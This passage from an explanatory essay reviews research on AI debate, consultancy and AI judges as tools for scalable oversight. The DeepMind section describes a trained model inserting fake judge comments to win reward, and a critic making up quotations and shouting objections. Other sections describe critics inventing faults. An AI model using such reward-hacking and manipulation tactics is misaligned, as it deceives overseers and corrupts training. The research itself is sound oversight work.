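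Under these looser labels, the order reversed. Judges that split the candidate got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, those with the rubric got 52 or 53, and those that split the reference got 50 to 52. The differences are tiny and come from one person's labels, so they can't show which method people in general would prefer. The reversal is easy to explain, because a judge that splits the reference enforces every detail in it, which helps when the details matter but hurts when they don't.

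Another test suggests the same thing. Two AI models wrote full answers to 50 ASQA questions, and judges that split the reference answer into claims accepted only 19% to 36% of them. Zhang hadn't confirmed that these answers were complete, so the judges may have been right to reject many of them, but they may also have rejected good answers for leaving out trivia.

Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what a complete answer contains. In this experiment, the reference answer defined that. There is no reference answer for whether a new AI system secretly pursues its own goals, but before reading a safety argument, a supervisor could still list what a good one should cover. The advantage disappears if the system being examined writes the list.

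### Debates in which the judge can see everything

An opposing debater can also point out what an answer leaves out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the researchers assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on every task. But where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate gave little or no gain over letting the judge answer alone, and extra rounds made no significant difference. The study also found that judges believed a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer about as readily as one who had chosen the right one. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones it used.

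The main experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used this harder case, in which nothing is hidden from the judge. A model called the proposer wrote a program or solved a puzzle made of coloured grids. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the answer and decided whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. Recchia and colleagues recommend this as the stronger baseline.

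The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers the judge catches with how often it is correct when it calls an answer wrong. The score for right answers works the same way. If 75% of the answers are right, a judge that approves every answer has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%.

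| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programs | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
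| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three pairs of models by 14 to 16 points and had no measurable effect on the other two. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the program, before reaching a correct verdict.

In the three pairs that benefited, the judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, wrongful approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because approving bad answers teaches the model to produce more of them.

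### A claim to check or a witness to believe

One of the programming tasks shows what a good critic can do. The program has to connect *n* points into a tree that branches out from a root, so that the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a target, *s*. A subtree's size is the number of points in it, including the point at its top. Three points can form only two shapes. The sizes add up to 5 if both of the other points hang directly from the root (3 + 1 + 1), and to 6 if the points form a chain (3 + 2 + 1). A target of 3 is therefore impossible, and in general the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program refused only targets below *n*, so it accepted three points with a target of 3.

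Without a critic, the judge approved the program. It traced the sample inputs from the problem and one trivial case with two points, then made a table of check marks. None of those inputs could expose the fault, although the verification looked careful. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge recalculated it, traced the case with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that the program would build a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the answer. The program passed only 4 of its 10 hidden tests.

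Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic gives the judge something small to verify in place of a difficult overall verdict. Programs suit this particularly well. Deciding whether a program works for every permitted input means judging the whole program, but checking what it does with one input, such as three points and a target of 3, takes only some addition, and a single failure proves the program wrong. By contrast, a research plan can be poor even when no single fact refutes it.

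In another debate, the critic found the fault, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection with 99% confidence. The proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 when its input *n* was 0. The critic objected that the program failed at *n* = 0, though it misreported the output as 0. The judge then wrote out a table and, in the row for *n* = 0, wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for this case and printed 1.

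The program was only a few lines long, so tracing it would have settled the matter. Elasky and colleagues describe this judge as treating the objection as testimony to reconcile with what everyone else had said, when it should have verified the objection against the program. The same model checked much more when there was no critic. Its rate of checking fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. When the judge saw only the answer, with no speeches, the rate was 67%, and adding just the critic's opening message cut it to 16%.

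### Did the judges check, or did they copy?

Debate failed for two of the five pairs, possibly because their judges stopped checking. But in both pairs the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even a diligent judge had little to learn from it. In the other three pairs, the critic was better and the judge kept checking. With five pairs, and both conditions always present or absent together, the experiment can't show which one mattered. The researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

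The successful judges' scores are also ambiguous. They were within 3 points of the critic's own score, which a judge could have matched exactly by copying the critic's verdict without reading the program. The evidence that the judges did more than copy comes from their transcripts, which Claude Opus sorted into categories. No human has yet tested how reliably it did so. The drop from 82% to 16% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact rates may be inaccurate.

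Copying would be harmless in this experiment because the critics could agree and mostly tried to be right, but it would be disastrous with a critic who wins by objecting.

The size of the benefit also depends on how badly the judge does without a debate. When a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, judged the Qwen debates about programs, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. This was because the stronger judge scored higher than the original on consultancies (81% compared with 69%) but no higher on debates. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the gain to 7.3 points for the same reason. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

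Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening message agreed with judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the theory of debate, later turns matter because they narrow the dispute, but a critic who names a failing input in the first message has already narrowed it. Extra text did not explain the benefit either. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairs, adding a second consultant did not significantly help one judge and made the other worse.

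### Checks that go wrong

A judge that does check can still be wrong. In one debate, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming that the program would overwrite the last item in a list whenever a certain index was −1, but the line just above ruled out that case. The judge's instructions had told it to verify the program independently and not to trust the proposer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that such instructions encouraged the judge to invent the error. Removing them helped this judge in consultancy but made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because it began to produce badly formatted verdicts.

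Critics also invent faults. They wrongly objected to correct programs in 3% to 11% of their decisions, but to correct puzzle answers in less than 2%. The researchers' explanation is that a false objection to a program is harder to detect, because a made-up account of what the program does can look convincing to a reader who isn't running it, whereas anyone can compare a made-up puzzle rule with the worked examples.

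On the puzzles, judges went wrong mainly by checking the answer against the proposer's rule without testing the rule itself. One proposer said that the output consisted of four quarters, with the original grid at the top left, mirror images of it beside and below, and a second copy at the bottom right. The judge found that the rows fitted this description and approved the answer, which was wrong in 165 cells. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicts the rule about the bottom-right quarter, but the judge never tried the rule on it. At least 89% of the wrongful puzzle approvals that the reviewers examined followed this pattern.

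The judge who approved the Sydney Harbour Bridge answer had the same problem. In both cases the answer determined what the judge checked, and it passed. A critic helps by suggesting a check that the proposer wouldn't have chosen.

### What an explanation does to a verdict

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how one-sided explanations, like those in consultancy, affected 14 AI judges assessing answers to questions about images. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with an ordinary one, a fall of 12.7 points. When the answer came with written-out reasoning, the fall was 13.8 points. Two of the 14 judges instead rejected more wrong answers.

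The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers, by 10.7 and 11.6 points. Explanations made them more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well they could tell the two apart. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because the additional correct answers they accepted nearly made up for the additional wrong ones. If nine answers in ten were wrong, there would be fewer correct answers to offset the errors, and the same rejection rates would lower accuracy from about 46% to 35%. This matters because developers most need oversight on hard questions, where wrong answers are common.

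The puzzle judges shifted in a similar way. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, 21.0% of its verdicts were wrongful rejections and 16.0% were wrongful approvals. Adding the proposer's defence cut wrongful rejections to 2.5% but raised wrongful approvals to 27.7%. In debate, wrongful approvals fell to 18.5% and wrongful rejections stayed below 1%. The defence helped the judge recognise correct answers but also made it less sceptical, and the critic made it more sceptical again.

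Splitting an answer into claims might not prevent this, since a single claim can come with an explanation just as a whole answer can. A judge could still decide on each claim before reading the argument for it.

### Training against an AI judge

None of these debaters had learned from the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a developer trains a model to give answers that an AI judge rates highly. The model may learn what the judge rates highly instead of how to solve the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, tested whether a debate opponent would prevent this.

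The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was the judge and stayed fixed throughout training. The trained model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who argued that it was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob.

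Without Bob, the judge's ratings kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert remarks made to look like comments from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy held close to its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded Alice using the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the AI judge instead of the true answers. The two-point gain is modest, but it probably matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without true answers can't tell when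 to stop training.

In early runs with no word limit, Bob wrote very long critiques and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers got their results by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, he used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. Telling him to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because he got more reward by objecting. Because of these runs, the researchers expect debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions to easier problems improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

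*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that a word limit may stop Bob from making some substantive criticisms, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. This should matter little in cross-examination, where a critic needs only enough words to point to one error. It would matter more when the flaw is in the way many parts of an answer fit together.

Rebuttals helped in one version of this experiment. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, letting Alice reply to Bob kept the judge accurate for longer. Against this judge, Bob had learned to make up quotations from Alice's solution, which she could then correct. She also learned to write her replies in capitals. With the ordinary judge, replies gave no advantage, much as Elasky and colleagues found.

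The researchers also tried to make solutions easier to check by having Alice, without an opponent, set out her work in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than without the numbering and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format drew effort away from the mathematics. Numbering the steps changes only the layout, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if a judge labelled each step.

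In a further test, they rewarded Bob for giving the right verdict himself, and he learned to do so. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. He could evidently learn to identify the right verdict, so much of the remaining difficulty was in convincing this judge of it.

### From AI judges to people

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that AI models will judge debates in future training, while people design the rules and audit the results. People who audit a verdict still have to judge an argument, so it matters which of these findings also hold for human judges.

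The finding about omissions very likely transfers to human judges, since most of the mistaken approvals by Ought's human judges happened because they overlooked missing evidence. The numbers may not transfer, because a person who read both texts about the bridge might notice the arch without a list, or might tire of checking long references that an AI judge would work through every time.

People also treat claims as testimony. Some of Recchia and colleagues' participants accepted GPT-4's answer because it was usually right. Many people would have no alternative. A judge who can't read code can't trace a program at *n* = 0, however clearly the critic explains the fault, and can only decide whom to believe. The particular judge who hears an objection has to be able to check it. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge on a sample with known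 answers, then reading transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says. Researchers could do the same with human judges, and could also ask them which claims they looked into.

Zhang's experiment provides much less evidence about factored evaluation, because every AI judge read the whole question and both answers before splitting anything. Telling a model not to split an answer also controls only what it writes, and it may still compare the texts claim by claim. Ought's participants had a different task because they mostly saw one step each. Researchers could imitate that task by giving each claim to a fresh copy of a model, as Barkallah and colleagues did with the modules of a proof.

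Debate may affect people and models differently. In Carro and colleagues' study, it made people more accurate but made some AI judges less accurate. In the DeepMind experiments, the judge and the debaters had similar designs and training. The researchers warn that a human judge facing a far more capable AI system may fail in other ways.

The judge in those experiments also never learned from being fooled. A person who saw fake comments from the judge in a solution would probably be suspicious and could warn the other judges. But people may never notice that they prefer longer or more confident answers, and a debater could exploit that preference throughout training.
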